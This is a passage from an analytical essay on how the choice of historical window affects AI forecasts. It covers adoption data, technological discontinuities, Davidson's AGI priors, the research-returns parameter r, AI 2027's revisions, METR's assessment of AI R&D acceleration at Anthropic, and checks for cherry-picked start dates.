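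*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer* makes a related complaint. Narayanan seems to expect AI to gradually become able, over the next few decades, to replace people in much of what they do, and the essay asks what is normal about that. Narayanan and Kapoor say they chose the word to oppose the view that AI is exceptional, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also decline to forecast beyond the world they describe because, they say, nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could have predicted electricity. Their precedent is therefore informative about the next decade or two, but they don't offer it for the later dates that many AI forecasts concern.

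They did make one prediction about capabilities, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interest, so the result doesn't refute the prediction as they worded it, but it does count against their broader expectation that AI would far outperform people at only relatively few real-world tasks.

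### Adoption so far

If AI follows the slow-diffusion precedent, many people will have access to it long before it changes their work much. The evidence on access points to fast uptake. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI when Narayanan spoke at the World Bank on *AI as Normal Technology*, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. By comparison, 1.2% of Americans used the internet in 1991 and 49% in 2001, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* found that people have taken up AI faster than most earlier technologies.

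Epoch AI also found that technologies in general have spread faster over time. That weakens the case that AI is special, since a new technology should spread faster than older ones. It also weakens any forecast that assumes AI will have the same delay as electricity.

The evidence on use is much weaker. Narayanan's slides put generative AI at between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, about the gain one study found among customer service staff, total output per hour would rise by between 0.1% and 0.9%. That is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the national accounts. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the journalist Derek Thompson noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, and thought this seemed to fit the "normal technology" view. But these figures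 also fit most rival views. In Nordhaus's model, for example, growth stays modest for decades before it explodes.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer narrower measures of AI use. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

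The reasoning-model figure also counts partly against their argument. They report that GPT-5 dramatically raised the use of such models because it chose automatically when to reason at length. One product release removed a barrier that had lasted a year, and users didn't have to learn anything. Some limits on diffusion are habits and laws, but others are design choices that a developer can change quickly.

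They also criticise a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. The chart stops there, but ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million, so its growth fell from about 50 million users a month to about 8 million. Early users were curious people responding to publicity, and the chart doesn't measure whether they changed how they work. The slow year was also a misleading window, because more than a billion people now use AI.

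Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to the personal computer, which took decades to spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, are closer matches. It adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies run inside their own software, and probably miss the heaviest individual users too. If these account for much of AI use, the estimates of work hours involving AI are too low.

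The data support a long gap between access and deep use, as with electricity. They are much weaker evidence that the gap will last thirty years, because the hours figures are old for this field and omit the channel where growth may be fastest.

### The farming and industrial revolutions

General-purpose technologies add about a percentage point to growth. A forecaster who thinks AI could do most human work may find that precedent too small and instead compare AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, when growth sped up across the whole economy. Hanson makes this comparison, treating AI as a candidate for the next growth mode after industry.

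With only two cases, the base rate depends almost entirely on how one measures time. Two revolutions in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE average one every 6,000 years, while a window that opens in 1700 contains one revolution in about 330 years. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson instead assumed that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to the technological progress made that year, so a year in the twentieth century counts for far more than a year in the Bronze Age. On that assumption, two events imply a yearly chance of at most about 1 in 130 today.

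Davidson treats this as a ceiling for human-level AI, since AI is only one of the developments that could transform society. He also concedes that perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to that of human-level AI, in which case the class is empty.

### Abrupt jumps in single technologies

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies have leapt ahead of their own trends, to get a base rate for a sudden leap in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

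AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead. AI Impacts counted a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of at least 100 years as a large discontinuity.

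*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Many came from records so sparse or noisy that a surprising data point was weak evidence of a real jump, so a researcher judged which ones clearly broke from an established trend. Ten events clearly did so, with jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. The paper describes each of them.

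| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
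| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts' cases are not a random sample. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes collecting about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes, then investigating those with usable data. Since people suggested technologies that seemed to have jumped, the 32% of trends with a clear jump of over 100 years of progress is at best an upper limit on the share for technologies in general.

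The size of a jump also depends on the historical window, because the old rate is calculated from some stretch of earlier data. For each new reading, a researcher decided where the current trend had begun and whether it was linear or exponential. For example, an invented series stands at 10 in 1900, 20 in 1967, 70 in 1987 and 210 in 1992. If the earlier trend is treated as linear, the rise from 70 to 210 equals 56 years of progress at the average rate for 1967–1987, but about 203 years at the average rate for 1900–1987.

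| Earlier trend | Years ahead in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Straight line since 1900 | 198 |
| Straight line since 1967 | 51 |
| Exponential since 1900 | 44 |
| Exponential since 1967 | 13 |

The same reading is a large discontinuity in the first row and barely one in the last. AI Impacts leaned towards exponential curves in unclear cases, which makes jumps smaller. It also waited for two jumps in a row before accepting that a trend had moved to a faster pace, which makes the second jump larger. That rule is probably part of why the 1866 telegraph cable counts as more than a thousand years ahead of trend, even though a cable had already worked for a month in 1858.

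The real data include cases as extreme as the invented one. Land speed records show no discontinuities when compared with one straight line through all the records, but four when compared with several shorter lines. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing along something close to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* is only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years, so the hyperbola that shrinks the jump would have been a terrible forecast.

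Whether a technology appears to jump ahead of trend depends on the measure as well as the window. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. For a message of 140 characters, it was two thousand years ahead of trend, but a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Aircraft improved steadily for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one could, all those years of progress in speed appeared in the record at once. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets as well as aircraft could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way.

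The base rate for AI also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per new reading. The trends averaged about 0.001 clear, large jumps a year each, which gives a 1% chance of one over ten years. But 1.4% of new readings were such jumps, so a series that sets 11 records, as many as METR's second edition contains, would have a 14% chance of at least one. AI trends produce new readings much faster than bridges or pyramids did, so counting by year probably makes a jump in AI look too unlikely. Separately, the selection of cases biases both figures upward.

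AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to even ten years of earlier progress in either of its two AI trends. Chess ratings rose very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. For image recognition, the group compared AlexNet with only two earlier years of competition results, which is too short a record to show much about normal progress.

Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should give more weight to the data that follow it. The pattern fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a steeper slope.

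### Counting the years without human-level AI

Most of Davidson's report concerns the method that counts each year without artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a failed attempt. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The historical window is the period over which he counts failures, usually starting in 1956.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of failing in the next year after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of failing in the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When the forecaster multiplies m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within m years is therefore

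m/(n + m + 1).

Davidson counted 64 years without AGI by 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If we instead forecast the ten years from 2026, counting from 1956 gives 70 years without AGI and a chance of 10/81, or 12%. Counting from 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives 14 years and a chance of 10/25, or 40%.

Davidson doesn't trust such figures, because Laplace's one-half for the first year implies a 91% chance that the founders of the field would have succeeded within ten years. The rule also gives 83% for the same ten years if each attempt lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month. If 1/N is the lower starting value that he uses instead, then after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance within m years is

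m/(N + n + m − 1).

| First-year chance | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12% | 27% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With a first-year chance of one-half, as in Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the chance of AGI in the next ten years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the same move raises the ten-year chance only from 2.6% to 3.1%. Someone who always thought AGI would be very hard learns little from 14 or 70 years of failure, so it hardly matters how many years they count. Their first-year chance matters much more, since changing it from 1/100 to 1/1,000 cuts the forecast by a factor of six to eight for any start date from 1956 onward.

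Davidson still had to choose a historical window, because he had to estimate the first-year chance from the record of other projects. He used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/3,000 at the least, 1/300 cautiously, 1/50 optimistically |
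| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten transformative ones, with fewer than half of one likely to succeed in a decade | below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two past events | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved in each year of research | about 1/170 |

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. He considers the first class the most relevant, but it consists of successes, which he tried to allow for in the cautious figure. The last class has the best data but is the least relevant, and its base rate now has a structural break because it comes from a time when people wrote the proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing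 conjecture, which dated from 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Someone could argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BCE. Counting from then would add thousands of years of failure and lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson replies that a year in the ancient world contained much less progress than a modern one. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BCE to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4% to 5%, compared with 8.9% when the count starts in 1956.

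He also tried counting effort instead of years. In one version, an attempt is a 1% rise in total researcher-years, and in another, it is a 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run.

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

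These are Davidson's estimates, made at the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036. The compute version gives the highest figures because training compute was growing so fast that the coming years would contain many attempts, but he still underestimated the growth. In his cautious case, he assumed developers would spend $100 million on the largest run by 2036, with each dollar buying 100 times as much compute as in 2020. Given GPT-3's cost and size, that implies about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, so nearly all the attempts that this case spread over 16 years took place in the first five.

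Davidson combined the versions by giving 30% weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method with diagrams, called the method useless because there was never a clear-cut first attempt that anyone could sensibly assign a probability to. Davidson defends the method by saying that the attempts are only a way of spreading probability over how much time or effort AGI will need. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but within a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of those from his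 own method.

The more serious limitation, which Davidson built in deliberately, is that the method uses only the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet and ignores any evidence of how close it is. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term chances too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Systems that can finish a week's work are a reason to raise those chances instead. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of a "minimal" form of AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. No start date in the table above gives a probability near that, even with Laplace's one-half.

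## How far do takeoff forecasts rest on a few recent years?

Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years rely mostly on evidence that Davidson's count leaves out, especially the prospect that AI systems will take over AI research. Better AI would then help produce better AI, and progress could speed up even if developers bought no more chips. Whether progress would speed up depends on how quickly research gets harder, and the evidence on that for modern AI starts around 2012. The evidence that the speed-up has already begun covers about a year.

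### The quantity r

Software efficiency is how much AI performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Researchers use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

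Charles Jones's equation for ideas gives the same result. Applied to software, it is dA/dt = R·A^φ, where A is software efficiency and R is research effort, and r equals 1/(1 − φ). If AI does the research, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). This is the growth law behind Roodman's 2047 forecast, with B equal to 1 − 1/r. If r is above 1, A therefore becomes infinite at a finite date.

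### Why a short, steady window gives only a ratio

Suppose software efficiency has tripled every year for a few years, while research effort has grown by some other constant factor each year. On a logarithmic scale both series are straight lines, so the data contain only two slopes, and r is one slope divided by the other. The growth rates in the table are invented for illustration. Its last three columns assume that AI takes over all the research at once and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

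| Yearly growth in effort | r | Pace after 5 software doublings | Pace after 10 | Curve reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.9 | 5.0 times the start | 25 times | 2.0 years |
| 2.5x | 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.5 years |
| 3.5x | 0.9 | 0.6 times | 0.4 times | never |

The three rows have the same software record but range from an explosion in two years to a slowdown. The result depends on how fast effort grew, which is hard to measure because researchers disagree about what to count. The LessWrong user dprkay guesses that the number of people working on AI capabilities grows 1.5x to 2x a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). With software tripling each year, that would put r between 1.6 and 2.7. Epoch AI's figures show compute spending at the leading companies growing 3x to 4x a year, and counting that as effort instead would put r between 0.8 and 1.0.

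The ratio also equals r only if software progress has settled into a steady pace. In the middle row, the true r would be 1.5 instead of 1.2 if the pace of software progress were rising by 20% a year, and 0.96 if it were falling by 20% a year. A change of that size is hard to detect in three or four years of noisy data. To estimate r precisely, a forecaster needs a period in which the growth rate of effort changed and software had time to respond, and a short, steady window doesn't contain one.

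### Published estimates

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They got about 1.4 for computer vision, using data from 2012 to 2022, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers log their tests in unusual detail. The lower estimate rests on better data, but chess is further from the systems that takeoff forecasts concern.

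Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and judged that r could well be above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the illustration above.

Longer records exist for other kinds of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Chips improved about 35% a year, which gives an r of about 5. The paper's estimates for the whole American economy since 1930 imply an r of about one third. These records cover four to eight decades, but their values of r differ even more than the estimates for software do. They narrow the range of r for software very little, so forecasters are left with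 the short software record.

### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

The forecast published with the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for AI to replace human programmers. It gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve in which the speedup since 2024 continues and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

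| Doublings still needed | Steady 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| any number | no limit | under 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, a system that starts a thousand times further back, or about ten doublings, reaches the forecast level only ten months later. The present level of AI therefore hardly affects the forecast date, which depends mostly on how quickly doubling times are assumed to shrink.

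The physicist who writes as titotal made this objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and also raised a more basic one, that METR's data do not single out the accelerating curve. The historical data support the second objection. GPT-2 came out six years before the best system of early 2025 and was at least ten doublings behind it. Run backwards, the accelerating curve takes seven years to cover ten doublings, and a steady seven-month doubling time takes just under six. The steady curve is slightly closer, but both are close, and they diverge sharply only in the forecast years.

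Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted that the model contained mistakes and corrected it, which pushed the dates later. He kept the accelerating curve on the conceptual grounds that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people hold this view. A commenter on that article objects that a junior programmer who can finish multi-week tasks alone is still far from able to guide a million-line project, which takes years. A short record of horizons measured in minutes and hours can't resolve this disagreement about what long tasks require.

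Naam compared the 80% horizons in AI 2027 with data from inside the companies and found them 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for 2026 and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario was much more accurate on other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July.

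### How the forecast moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project built a new model at the end of 2025. It estimates when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. The first version relied on time horizons. In August 2026 the group called that method's weaknesses "huge", partly because people disagree strongly about whether horizons should grow superexponentially, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

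Two other methods estimate the date of the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and the other from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is about May 2028.

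The doubling time comes from very little data. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in autumn 2025 and 4x seven months later, which would mean a doubling every two months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. The forecast uses 3.5 months instead because the newer system was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time again in deference to colleagues. The same calculation gives spring 2027 with a doubling time of two months and late 2027 with 3.5 months.

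All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because the methods use different measures, but all three extrapolate from the same short period of rapid growth. If that period is unusual, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

| Date | New evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Faster time horizons since 2024 | AI 2027 sets the takeoff in 2027 |
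| July 2025 | Corrections to the model, and a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down | Lifland's median for AGI is 2033 |
| November 2025 | Early results from the new model | Lifland's median for AGI is 2035 |
| April 2026 | METR's second edition and three new systems | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
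| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The rows concern different milestones, so they can't be read as one series, but the direction of revision reversed twice in 19 months. One input to the April 2026 revision was the current doubling time of METR's horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut this estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut it to 4.5, partly because new systems had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after seeing a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about half a year.

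In August 2026 Lifland wrote that the old model's date of December 2028 for superhuman coding now looked too early, and that his own estimate of 2030 looked closer to right. By 10 November he and his colleagues expected AI to reach a harder milestone, replacing human researchers, in 2027. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their largest single reason was a study of one company.

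### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the study on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them. They based this judgement partly on evidence they could not publish.

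METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anyone estimating r for a leading developer would want this material. Anthropic also removed the name of the non-AI factor that one researcher favored as an explanation for the acceleration.

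METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. Its staff guess that AI caused about 80% of the present speed-up, but they think other factors probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues used the 80% guess to calculate the figure behind their new dates. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. With the most aggressive author's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

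Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up AI progress only about 1.2 times, because experiments also need compute. On the same conversion, the 1.7-fold figure for overall progress would require researchers to be about four times as productive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up far higher in informal polls, at about 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated a more modest speed-up of at least twofold from the amount of code Anthropic merges each day. In spring 2026, that amount was eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

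### What other breaks would give

METR's comparison splits the data where Anthropic's scores bend upwards. In November 2026 the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noted that the bend also appears in Epoch AI's public index, so it is not an artefact of Anthropic's private tests. Splitting at a bend still has a drawback, because any slow months just before it go into the baseline. METR warns that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is.

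| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR, break in October 2025 | 1.9x |
| METR, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7x |
| dprkay, a jump at Claude Mythos and a new slope after it | 1.63x |
| dprkay, the same with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69x |

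The second row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a single number, because METR found that most of those alternatives fit the data about as well as its main analysis. The confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit.

Dprkay's refits of METR's published chart replace the October break with a later one. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally in February 2026, and it was much stronger than other models from around that time. If Mythos was a one-off jump, it accounts for part of the rise since October, and the new slope is less steep. Even then, the pace has risen by more than 60%, and the slope before Mythos already includes a few fast months, which makes the ratio smaller. Dprkay guesses that the pace for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times the old rate and has only recently reached 2 times, but warns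 that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

The internal models are the best evidence that the trend has steepened rather than jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single step and that nothing else had changed. The newer unreleased models continue along a steeper line, which a single step can't explain. However, two of them share dates with public models, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair comes from the same underlying model. If so, the pairs don't count as independent observations.

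The baseline affects policy as well as forecasts. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and plausibly caused by AI. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed it. But METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, and the fastest sustained rate within that period would be higher. If it was 20% higher, METR's speed-up factor of 1.9 would fall to 1.6. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

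### New kind of research or few observations

The main defence of a short window is that AI systems only recently became able to do much AI research, so older data can't show what happens when they do. Davidson's case for starting an economic window around 1880 has the same form. METR's evidence supports this defence of a short window. One researcher told its evaluators that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas.

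But this defence requires that AI assistance caused the break, and the timing allows another explanation. Nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the fastest developer should now be improving its models about four times as fast as the old trend, and none is. Each company's pace has doubled only once, so Anthropic's doubling may be the gain from reasoning models arriving a year late.

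This fits two of METR's own findings, that other factors mattered in late 2025 and that the rise shrinks to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR says the smaller figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others' are. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits less well with the large productivity gains that Anthropic's staff describe, which would be odd if AI were contributing little. It also doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the removed evidence, attributed most of the present speed-up to AI. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Conclusions that go against people's own expectations are somewhat more credible, though readers can't check what changed their minds.

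Even if AI caused the whole rise, one year of it gives little information about r. Extra research effort speeds up progress immediately, whatever the value of r. The value of r determines whether the pace then keeps rising as better software adds more effort. With an r of 0.9, progress would still speed up at first, as it has now, and slow down later. A forecaster would have to watch software efficiency double several more times to tell this case from one in which the pace keeps rising.

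Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are sensitive to single observations. Their February 2027 median for a superhuman AI researcher comes from simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because histories that pass through both points accelerate less than those that pass through one. In another of their methods, assuming that AI had contributed nothing a year ago gives July 2027, while trusting the staff surveys, in which AI was already helping, gives December. That assumption moves the forecast by five months, on a horizon of about a year.

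## How can one tell whether a window was picked to suit the conclusion?

Lifland and colleagues published results for several sets of assumptions, so readers can see how the assumptions affect the forecast. Many forecasters publish a single date based on a single window. A reader can check such a forecast by looking for warning signs in the text, refitting the trend to other windows, trying the method on past dates, and testing whether the data contain a break where the window starts. The forecaster's reason for choosing the window is worth weighing only after these checks.

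### Warning signs

- **An unexplained start date.** The best reasons are ones the forecaster could have given before fitting anything. Epoch AI's reason for starting its compute trend in 2010, the use of graphics chips for training, did not depend on the growth rate that resulted.
- **A start at a low point, or an end at an outlier.** A low start or a high end makes growth look faster, as AlphaGo Zero did at the end of OpenAI's compute trend. A start at a peak makes a trend look flat.
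- **Different windows for different series in one argument.** The gap between training runs that grow 5x a year and a chip supply that grows 2.5x a year is an example, because the first figure uses data since 2020 and the second uses data since 2024. There is often a harmless explanation, such as records that begin in different years, but the argument should still hold over the years that the series share.
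- **A window that changes between editions.** METR's first headline trend started in 2019, and it later added trends from 2023 and 2024. It published all three, so readers can see the effect. It would be more worrying if the old window had disappeared without comment.

### Scanning the start dates

A window scan recomputes the same estimate for every reasonable start date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for more than a hundred models. Fourteen of them set new records between March 2022, the date listed for GPT-3.5, and November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the slope of a least-squares line through the records from each start date to November 2025. The last column shows where that line would be on 9 November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 came out and raised the record to 174.

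| Window starts | Records in the window | Points per year | Forecast for 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 14 | 10.4 | 161 |
| March 2023 | 13 | 12.7 | 165 |
| February 2024 | 12 | 16.0 | 170 |
| Mid-May 2024 | 10 | 15.3 | 169 |
| September 2024 | 8 | 13.5 | 167 |
| December 2024 | 7 | 12.1 | 165 |
| Early April 2025 | 6 | 12.6 | 166 |

A forecaster who wanted the fastest trend would start the window in February 2024. The record had risen by less than one point in the previous eleven months, and the jump of 2024 was about to begin. As the start date moves later, the slope rises while the slow early years drop out of the window, then falls once the jump drops out too.

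Yet the window that looks most cherry-picked also gave the best forecast. All seven windows gave forecasts below 174, so progress in 2026 was faster than any of them implied. Rescoring may explain part of the shortfall, as it has already moved GPT-6 Astra's score by three points.

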